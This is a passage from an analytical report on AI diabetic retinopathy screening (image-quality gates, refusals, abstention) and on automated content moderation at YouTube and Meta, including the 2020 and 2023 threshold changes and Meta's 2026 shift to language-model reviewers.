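A program can also accept every image and still perform poorly. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared three programs on 500 eyes at Indian public clinics. Two accepted every eye. One of these flagged 89% of eyes, although only 27% had disease according to the reference grading. The other, which the project chose because it performed best overall, had a sensitivity of 68%. Only 16 eyes were ungradable by the reference standard, so most of these errors occurred on gradable photographs and can't be explained by the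 lack of refusals.

### Who pays for a refusal

Much of the burden of a refusal falls on patients, through travel, lost work and worry. Older patients bear more of it because the software refuses their images more often. Patients may also lose the benefit of an immediate answer. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as a comparison group. Clinics spend staff time on refusals and make extra referrals, and a refusal may not count toward a screening target.

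A refused image costs the software's maker little and mostly takes up other people's time. Strict image requirements even improve the maker's published accuracy, because sensitivity and specificity usually cover only accepted images. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Digital Diagnostics takes contractual liability for its software's diagnoses. This gives the company another reason to be strict, since a wrong result can cost it money.

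Sales and screening goals create pressure to refuse fewer images. AEYE Health advertises its high coverage. Google has licensed its model to partners in India and Thailand with a goal of six million free screenings over ten years, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. If the software refused images from a fifth of those patients, 1.2 million people would need another examination.

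Loosening the gate could be as simple as changing a setting. Brant and colleagues set it to favor accurate diagnosis and say it could in principle be adjusted for each institution. An institution might have a good reason to loosen it, for example if few patients whose photographs are refused ever see a specialist. But the published 97% sensitivity applies to photographs that passed the original gate. A clinic that accepts worse photographs is working outside the tested conditions and needs to measure the error again.

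Some programs are built with a less strict check on image quality. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (2023) describes one that researchers tested in Dominica, which prompts the operator to retake a poor image but grades every image regardless of quality. A busy operator could ignore the prompt and still get a grade.

All this is evidence of incentives, the middle grade of evidence. None of these studies documents a clinic or maker relaxing an image-quality check to meet a target. Google's documented response in Thailand was to add specialist review. Better photography can also raise coverage without accepting worse images. In the German study, the software refused 46.9% of one medical student's patients on the student's first day with the camera and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, it refused 18.8%,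 so operators may need regular practice as well as initial training.

Operators might also be less tempted to bypass the image-quality check if the software explained its refusals better. *Fractal dimension of retinal vasculature as an image quality metric* (2022) argues that frequent refusals without a convincing reason discourage operators, and recommends a continuous quality score instead of a "good" or "poor" label.

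### Clear photographs of unfamiliar eyes

A quality gate checks whether a photograph is clear, so it can accept a sharp image of something the software was not built to recognize. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. It also cleared 13 of 26 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. These results are not errors under the product's intended use, and the FDA requires a warning that the software does not detect other diseases. But a patient who is told that the software found nothing may think the whole eye is healthy.

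Images from patients unlike those in the training data can also pass a check for focus and exposure. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a program trained on images from a Chinese population and used in Australia, where its specificity was lower for Aboriginal patients than for others.

*Abstention* is a broader approach in which software gives no answer when it is uncertain, even if the image is clear. Nguyen and colleagues developed a model that screens three-dimensional scans for diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina, and passes uncertain cases to a specialist. In *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection*, Xi (2026) reports that the model's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were all above 90% in a real screening program.

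Abstention involves the same trade-off as a quality gate. *AutoMorph* (2022) describes a program that measures retinal blood vessels, with a confidence threshold added to its quality check. The threshold let fewer bad images through but discarded more good ones. The gate in IDx-DR also makes both kinds of mistake. In the German study, it refused 5.1% of the available images that ophthalmologists considered gradable and accepted 2.8% that they did not.

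A confidence threshold also works only if the software gives its wrong answers lower confidence scores. A model trained on few examples of another eye disease may, with high confidence, mistake its signs for retinopathy or find nothing. Testing on more photographs of the usual kind would not reveal these errors. Developers would need to test the software on other diseases, cameras and groups of patients, and count how often it answers when it should have abstained.

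## Content moderation in two emergencies: 2020 and 2023

On social networks, human reviewers decide on posts that software can't classify with confidence. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home because of Covid-19 and relied more on software. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let its software act on posts and comments with a lower estimated chance of breaking the rules than before.

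### How software and reviewers share the work

A moderation *classifier* scores how likely each post is to break a rule. The software then leaves the post up, takes it down or sends it to a person, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. In a simple version, the software removes posts that score above 80%, sends those between 40% and 80% to a reviewer, and leaves the rest up.

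Reviewers correct many of the software's mistakes. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. Their decisions also help to train the software.

A company can therefore widen the software's use without changing the model, either by removing the reviewers and letting the software decide the uncertain cases or by lowering the threshold. Either change takes the system outside its tested conditions.

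### YouTube removes more videos

In March 2020, YouTube announced that it would temporarily rely more on technology so that fewer people had to come into its offices. It warned that software would remove some videos without human review, including some that broke no rules, and that appeals would take longer. It said it would not issue strikes, its formal penalties, for these removals unless it was highly confident that the videos broke its rules. Facebook gave a similar warning, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "we may be a little less effective in the near term", according to Michigan Public (2020).

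YouTube chose to let software remove more videos, accepting lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check. The removal totals below come from Tubefilter (2020), and most of the other figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
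|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos YouTube removed in spring 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The share is high even in ordinary times. It was 93% two years later, when YouTube removed only 4.4 million videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022). The main change in 2020 was therefore that fewer people checked the software's findings before YouTube acted on them.

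The doubled success rate of appeals is good evidence that accuracy fell, because creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but it doesn't show how many removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos, 1.4% of all removals, are a minimum. If half of all removals had been mistakes, the total would be 5.7 million, but that is probably far too high because people who know they broke the rules seldom appeal. However, some creators may not have bothered to appeal a removal that carried no strike. Only checking a random sample could narrow the range, and the European duty to report accuracy did not yet exist.

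By September 2020, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that the company had chosen to err on the side of protecting users. According to Tubefilter, he said people were especially important for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

### Facebook and Instagram act on less self-harm content

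Facebook and Instagram removed less content in some of the most sensitive categories because of the shortage of reviewers. The table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on in 2020, according to its own reports and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
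| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

A fall in these numbers can mean that users posted less harmful material, that software detected less of it, or that fewer people were available to review what the software detected. Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president in charge of this work, blamed the shortage of reviewers. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) added that reviewers help improve the technology that finds identical or nearly identical copies of banned content. Losing reviewers could also reduce detection, because software can't match copies of an image that nobody has confirmed as harmful.

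The timing supports this explanation for Instagram, where action on self-harm content fell by 79% in the spring and recovered in the summer. Facebook still had fewer reviewers than usual that summer, but it assigned them to the most sensitive content first, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). Evidently, how the company used its reviewers mattered as well as how many it had.

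The explanation fits Facebook itself less well. Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of self-harm content in late 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Reviewers went home only in March. Even if Facebook had taken no action that month, the first-quarter figure would have fallen by only about a third, to 3.3 million, so something else must have caused much of that quarter's drop.

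It is also unclear how much more self-harm content people saw. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) estimated that such content made up less than 0.05% of views on each platform. Exposure could have risen several times over and still been below 0.05%.

Facebook acted on more hate speech, by contrast. Rosen attributed the increase to better detection in English and wider automation in languages including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese, so the software had changed too. Mistakes were harder to correct because Facebook could not always offer appeals. It restored 533,000 posts without waiting for an appeal after removing them under its terrorism rules, equal to about 6% of the posts it acted on under those rules that quarter.

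### The warning about Arabic and Hebrew

Before October 2023, Meta had a detailed account of where its moderation was weak. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy. BSR found no intentional bias, but several instances of unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, as summarized in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022).

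BSR concluded that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, while more rule-breaking Hebrew content stayed up. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew. The Arabic classifiers were also probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, because it is less common and they had learned from the decisions of reviewers who did not always understand it. On peak days, reviewers faced up to ten times the usual number of cases, and too few of them spoke Arabic or Hebrew.

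BSR did not know how much content in each language broke the rules, so it could not calculate how much Meta should have removed. Its findings were still a clear warning that a given score might be less reliable in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects.

BSR made 21 recommendations, including better routing of Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, and a team to measure wrongful removals and missed violations during a crisis. According to Meta (2025), the company agreed to carry out 10 in full and four in part, and to study whether six more were feasible. It began routing posts by dialect in November 2024, more than a year after the second emergency began.

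### Lower thresholds after October 7

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after the 2023 attack, and Meta strengthened its automatic filters. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley et al., The Wall Street Journal, 2023) reports that the comments continued, and that a manager said the Palestinian territories were a particular source of them. Meta then made the filters stricter again, in those territories alone. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, and one employee wrote in an internal forum that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed".

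In a December 2023 letter to Zuckerberg, US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the thresholds that the Journal had reported.

| Where | Score at which Meta hid a comment |
|---|---|
| Normal setting | 80% |
| Much of the Middle East after October 7 | 40% |
| Palestinian territories soon afterwards | 25% |

The Oversight Board has confirmed that Meta lowered thresholds, but it has not confirmed these figures. Its decisions concern the automatic removal of content, which is more severe than hiding a comment. The board said the changes affected policies on graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta told the board that they applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The evidence for a stricter setting in the Palestinian territories alone therefore concerns comments and comes from the Journal's reporting.

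Meta was more cautious with Hebrew. In September 2023 it reported that it had a working Hebrew classifier, but according to the Middle East Institute, it acknowledged internally after October 7 that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Leaving an insufficiently tested classifier off was reasonable, but Meta did not show the same caution in the Palestinian territories, where it gave its filters more power despite BSR's warning about the local dialect.

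### What moving a threshold does

In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores 10,000 comments by how likely each is to break the rules, then acts without human reviewers. The scores are accurate, so about 60% of the comments that score between 40% and 80% break the rules.

| Score | Comments | Break the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 40% to 80% | 800 | 480 | 320 |
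| 25% to 40% | 1,000 | 320 | 680 |
| Below 25% | 7,700 | 385 | 7,315 |

Adding up the rows above each threshold gives the following results.

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Wrongly hidden | Share of hidden comments that are harmless | Rule-breaking comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 1,185 |
| 40% | 1,300 | 370 | 28% | 705 |
| 25% | 2,300 | 1,050 | 46% | 385 |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% cuts the number of missed comments by about two-thirds but hides 21 times as many harmless ones.

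Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the chance that a comment breaks the rules, hiding it does more good than harm when

*p* × harm of missing a bad comment > (1 − *p*) × harm of hiding a harmless one.

A threshold of 80% makes sense if hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing an abusive one, while 25% makes sense if missing the abusive comment is three times as bad.

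A war can also change what a score means. Suppose abusive comments rise from 5% to 15% of the total, and the classifier distinguishes them from harmless ones as well as before. A comment that scores 25% had odds of 1 to 3 of breaking the rules. The new odds are

(1/3) × (0.15/0.85) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 1.12,

which is a probability of about 53%. In that case, a lower threshold partly corrects scores that have become too low, and Meta's decision looks more reasonable.

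But harmless comments change in a war too. More people write about killings and armed groups to mourn, report or condemn, and a classifier may give their comments high scores. If 15% of the comments scoring between 25% and 40% broke the rules, lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% would hide 850 harmless comments for every 150 abusive ones. The weakness that BSR suspected in Palestinian Arabic would make such mistakes more likely where Meta reportedly set its lowest threshold. Meta could have found out which effect was larger by having people who knew the dialect check a sample of hidden comments.

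### The hospital and hostage videos

In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a classifier removed the video under Meta's rule on graphic content, and software then rejected the user's appeal. No person reviewed either decision. After the board took up the case, Meta said it could not be sure the video showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited, and restored the video behind a warning screen.

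The board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. However, the software rejected the appeal because its score indicated "a high confidence level", so it might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The case is better evidence of the harm of leaving out human reviewers. A reviewer could at least have noticed that no organs were clearly visible, and an appeal offers little protection if it relies on the same kind of score as the removal.

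In the board's other case, a Facebook user had posted a video of a woman begging for her life as Hamas militants took her hostage on October 7. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* explains that software removed the video because it matched one in a bank of known footage. This case did not depend on a threshold. Meta's rules at the time prohibited footage of visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even if the person sharing it condemned the attack.

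The board accepted that rule for the first days because it protected the hostages' dignity. But families then began sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release. Around October 20, Meta started allowing the videos behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, because it was unsure it had enough reviewers to cover everyone. It didn't extend the exception to all users until November 16, which the board ruled was too long a delay.

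Nobody outside Meta knows how many posts it wrongly removed. Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases of removed or restricted content in October and November 2023, all but one involving peaceful support for Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, the user could not appeal. Human Rights Watch had asked the public for examples, and it cautions that they may not reflect the overall distribution. Many of the cases involved Meta's rules on spam or dangerous organizations, so they can't be attributed to the lower thresholds. The collection is good evidence that Meta wrongly restricted many posts, but it doesn't show how often this happened or whether it affected Palestinians more than Israelis.

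### The case for acting quickly

The companies had serious reasons for these decisions. In 2020, keeping reviewers in shared offices would have put them at risk of infection. In October 2023, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were circulating videos of hostages, and people feared they would broadcast executions. Violent material can spread widely before a human reviewer sees it. A platform can restore a video it removed by mistake, but it can't undo the harm that footage of a killing has already done to viewers or the victim's family.

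The Oversight Board agreed that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures. YouTube and Meta also withheld many of the strikes that normally follow a removal, so users were less likely to lose their accounts over a mistaken removal. But restoring a post later does not fully repair the damage, because news of an attack matters most in the first hours. The board noted that people near the fighting may need such information for their safety.

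The companies publicly explained many of these changes, so the evidence about their reasons is unusually direct. YouTube wrote that it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. The pressure came mainly from a shortage of reviewers and a fear of serious harm, and none of the evidence connects the changes to revenue.

Staffing is partly a business decision, though. Meta could not have known when the next war would begin, but after May 2021 it knew that a war could multiply its caseload. BSR had recommended that Meta work out how many Arabic and Hebrew reviewers it needed on standby. Employing fewer reviewers saves a company money in quiet periods but makes it rely more on software in a crisis. The savings are an incentive to keep staffing low, but they are not evidence that Meta did so for that reason.

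### Whether the changes were temporary

| Change | Announced | Time limit | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2020 | Yes, with a warning about mistakes | Described as temporary, with no end date | Largely, starting by September 2020 |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Yes, with a warning about mistakes | No end date | Partly, by November 2020 |
| Meta's thresholds, 2023 | Regional figures came from the press | Described as temporary, with no end date | Not by December 11, 2023 |

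YouTube handled its change best. It told users in advance what would go wrong, published figures that showed the drop in accuracy, and brought reviewers back. Facebook was also open about the effects, but it gave users less chance to correct mistakes. Both companies had an obvious need to bring reviewers back, which was not the case at Meta in later years, when it began replacing reviewers with language models.

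Meta's 2023 thresholds were much harder for users to learn about. On October 13, Meta announced some of its emergency measures, including the decision to withhold strikes, but users could not know what score would hide a comment in their region. The Oversight Board had previously told Meta to announce exceptions to its rules along with "their duration and notice of their expiration". The same principle would suit threshold changes, which can affect what people can post as much as changes to the written rules.

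The board's decisions did not produce a deadline. They contained no formal recommendations, so Meta said there would be "no further updates", according to The Times of Israel's *Oversight Board rules Facebook wrongfully removed 2 Israel-Hamas war posts*. Meta's final report on the BSR review, published in December 2025, does not mention the thresholds, and there appears to be no public statement that Meta restored them.

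In January 2025, Meta announced a general change in the opposite direction. Its software would need much higher confidence before removing content, and Meta would usually wait for a user report before acting on less serious violations. Meta presented this as a way to reduce mistaken removals across its platforms, so the announcement does not show when, or whether, the emergency settings for Israel and the Palestinian territories ended.

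## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

In 2020, Facebook and YouTube relied more on software because the COVID-19 pandemic had sent their reviewers home. In 2026, Meta began replacing reviewers with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and it intends the change to last. Meta reports that the models make fewer mistakes than its human staff, but it has not published the tests in detail, so outsiders can't check whether it uses the models only where they have proved better.

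### The March 2026 announcement

Meta's older software sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). A language model may handle unfamiliar wording better because it can apply a written rule from its instructions to a post. Meta was already testing such models in 2025. That December, it predicted "less human review in areas that can be easily automated" in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

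On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy the new systems across its apps over the next few years, once it had seen them "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". It would then rely less on outside vendors. Meta has paid moderators from companies such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled.

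Meta made the condition stricter in a longer explanation, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), where it promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently done better than existing systems "in all of our tests". Some news coverage treated the condition as already met. For example, The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported Meta as saying that the new systems performed consistently better.

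The early results were good. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. In these tasks, software can look for deception or sexual offers. Meta gave no comparable results for hate speech or political violence, where the same words can be a threat, a quotation or a joke.

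### From half of review requests toward nine in ten

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta planned to reduce human involvement further by the end of the year, and human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90%. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presented 90% as a goal for all review, but heise online and 凤凰网科技 limit it to certain types of content.

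Half of review requests is much less than half of all moderation. In the first half of 2025, automation already accounted for 81% of Facebook's removals of posts and other user content in the European Union, according to Meta (2025). Language models are now taking over work that Meta had still been sending to people, which probably includes many of the harder cases.

Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, heise online reported. Two models can make different mistakes on the same posts, so Meta would have to repeat any test of Gemini with Muse Spark, even if Gemini had done well.

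By December 2026, Meta apparently had not said whether it had reached 90% for any type of content. It had cut its EU moderation staff by 23%, from about 7,700 in March to 5,900 by August, according to Shopifreaks' *Instagram reaches 297 million EU users against Facebook's 264 million* (2026). In late November, employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size and that others no longer existed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their complaint that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't.

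Meta rejected the criticism. It said its latest tests showed that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than humans and found 10% more violations. It had given the same two figures in the summer.

### What a 13% average can hide

The two figures together are more impressive than either alone, because Meta could not have achieved both just by lowering its threshold for removal. A model that improves on both measures, on the same posts, must be better at telling violations from harmless posts.

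However, the average error rate can fall while one group of users fares much worse. Suppose reviewers make the wrong decision on 5% of posts in every language. A model lowers this rate to 4% in the languages that account for 95% of posts, but raises it to 11% in the other languages.

| | Posts | Errors by reviewers | Errors by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger languages | 95,000 | 4,750 (5%) | 3,800 (4%) |
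| Smaller languages | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 550 (11%) |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 4,350 (4.35%) |

In this invented example, total errors fall by 13%, the same as Meta's figure, while errors in the smaller languages more than double. Meta's models may have improved in every language, but the overall figure could be the same either way.

Such a gap may exist in some languages. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. Software that covers a language can process it, but its accuracy can still vary. Before 2023, consultants warned Meta that its older classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic.

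Research on other models has found similar differences. For *AfriHate* (2025), Muhammad and colleagues had native speakers label posts in 15 African languages, then tested how well several models, including large language models, detected hate and abuse. Performance depended heavily on the language. *RabakBench* (Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested safety filters on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil as people use them in Singapore, and many performed considerably worse on them. Neither study tested Meta's current systems, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

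### What a release test would need

Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before release, requires the model to meet accuracy benchmarks, and monitors it afterward. The strength of this evidence depends on the details of the comparison, the benchmarks, and the monitoring.

The test needs a *reference set*, a collection of posts for which Meta has established the right decision. Several reviewers who know the language and local context should judge each post separately, and policy specialists should settle disagreements. The set should include posts that nobody reported, or it will leave out violations that both people and software overlook. It should also exclude posts from the model's training data, because the model could do well on those by having learned the answers. This is a practical concern at Meta, which trained its models partly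 on reviewers' past decisions in appeals.

The comparison should be blind, meaning that the model and the reviewers judge the same posts and the graders don't know which decisions came from the model. Meta would also have to say which reviewers it used, because a contractor rushing through posts in a second language is easier to outperform than a specialist with time to read the whole thread. If Meta's most experienced reviewers supply the correct answers the decisions are graded against, the "humans" who made more mistakes must be other staff.

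Results for each language and type of violation require separate samples. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of posts each side has to judge is roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Detecting the average improvement in the example, from 5% to 4.35%, takes about 16,500 posts. Detecting the rise from 5% to 11% in a smaller language takes only about 320, but they all have to be in that language. A random sample of 16,500 would contain just 165 posts in a language with a 1% share.

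Meta's EU report names 14 types of violation in user content. Testing each type in 80 languages, with 320 posts per combination, would take about 360,000 posts. That would be a big project, but the number is small compared with the 23.8 million pieces of content that Facebook removed in the EU in six months. Some combinations would be too rare to fill a sample, and Meta could leave those to human reviewers until it had enough data.

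Finally, Meta needs a rule for when to return decisions to human reviewers. For example, it could return Tamil hate-speech decisions if a weekly check finds errors above a set rate. Software can deteriorate suddenly, as in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The rule also requires reviewers to be available. Once Meta ends a contract with a vendor, it may take months to find and train reviewers who know the same languages.

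### What Meta has published

| Part of the test | Published | Apparently unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Meta compares models with its most experienced reviewers | Number of posts, how Meta chose them, who set the right answers |
| Comparison | 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, on average | The underlying error rates, which reviewers took part, whether grading was blind |
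| Breakdown | Selected results on scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation | Results by language and for most types of violation |
| Going back | A promise to monitor models and adjust them quickly | The error rate at which people would take over again |

Meta publishes one general measure of wrongful removals, *enforcement precision*, which is the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale reports over 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook in that 2025 quarter. At that volume, a change of one percentage point in precision would affect more than 3.6 million posts.

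These figures are the best public evidence in Meta's favor. If the new models were making removals much less accurate overall, precision should have fallen as they took over half of the review requests, but it did not. However, Meta calculates precision itself and publishes only a global average. Precision also doesn't measure how many violations stay up.

Meta estimates *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta credits to language models. But Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence too. If a model does not recognize a new slur, it may fail to remove the post or count it as a violation, so Meta needs people to check some of the sampled content.

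Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. It overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). The cases came from several platforms in the year to March 2026, and people chose which to bring, so the figure is not an error rate for Meta or a test of its new models.

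EU law also requires Meta to report by type of violation, which shows how much variation an average can hide. The table uses Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025, before the main switch to language models. The last column is the number of posts restored after an appeal divided by the number of appeals.

| Reason for removal | Share of removals automated | Restored, as a share of appeals |
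|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77% | 46% |
| Dangerous individuals and organizations | 71% | 41% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Users won more than half of their appeals over nudity but about one in eight over hateful conduct. Appeals tended to succeed more often in categories that relied more on automation, though the categories also differ in other ways and people do not appeal at random. Users would learn far more from similar figures for language models, broken down by category and language, than from a 13% average.

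It is unproven whether Meta has used its models beyond their tested limits. Employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, without adequate measures of performance, and that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta denies this. It may hold detailed results that justify every step, or it may have relied on an average that obscures poor results in some languages.

### Wrongful bans

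Losing an account is worse than losing a post because the user can also lose years of photographs, contacts and business. In 2025, BBC News reported that Meta had banned Instagram users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. In the first half of that year, Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically. Most of these terminations were probably correct, since the total includes huge numbers of fake accounts, but users filed 3.8 million complaints and Facebook restored about 862,000 accounts.

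The complaints continued in 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion for alleged fraud and deception, and a week later it rejected her appeal. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells both cases from a New York Times investigation. It also reports that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

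Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the language models and may even be a reason to replace the older tools. But the reply covers only those five accounts, and Meta has apparently not published how many bans the new systems have made or how many it later reversed.

The reply also doesn't resolve the problem of appeals. In March, Meta promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts, including a 20-year-old profile. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, she learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed, and afterward she could reach only chatbots. A person could have reviewed the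 case in that time, but not thoroughly.

Human reviewers do not guarantee a fair process either. In June, Meta's Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" about how the company disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). On December 2, the board took up another ban, over a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders. A human reviewer had found that violation, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

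European regulators have won a smaller change. Under commitments that became binding at the end of November, Meta has four months to let EU users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post explain why in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). This gives whoever reviews the appeal more information, but Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) lists unjustified account bans among the problems the commitments leave unsolved.

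### Savings, accuracy and reviewers' welfare

Anonymous sources with inside knowledge told the Financial Times that replacing reviewers could save Meta billions of dollars a year, and suggested that the main purpose was to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denies that. No internal document is public, so this evidence is weaker than the written targets at naviHealth, but it is stronger than an incentive alone.

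Meta could have afforded to keep its reviewers while it tested the models for longer. Its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, and its operating profit fell largely because of a legal settlement. Meta spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in that quarter and expects capital expenditures of $135–145 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). A saving of $3 billion a year would cover only about 2% of those expenditures.

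Accuracy and speed are plausible motives too. The gains against scams are large, and software can respond to a sudden event without waiting for a vendor to hire people. These motives would conflict with saving money only where the model was cheaper but worse, for example in a language with few speakers.

Meta also says that the technology suits repetitive reviews of graphic content, where it could spare people harm. Harrison Dupré notes that poorly paid moderators at a contractor in Kenya had to look at some of the most disturbing material online. But concern for reviewers can't explain why Meta would automate the review of ordinary advertisements, and workers who lose their contracts also lose their income.

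### TikTok's cuts

TikTok began cutting moderation staff earlier. In October 2024, Reuters reported that the company was laying off several hundred people, many of them in Malaysia, as it shifted toward AI moderation. In August 2025, BBC News reported that TikTok had put hundreds of moderation jobs in London at risk. TikTok described this as a reorganization to concentrate the work in fewer places, so part of the London reduction was a relocation. Meta, by contrast, said it planned to have software take over the work of outside vendors.

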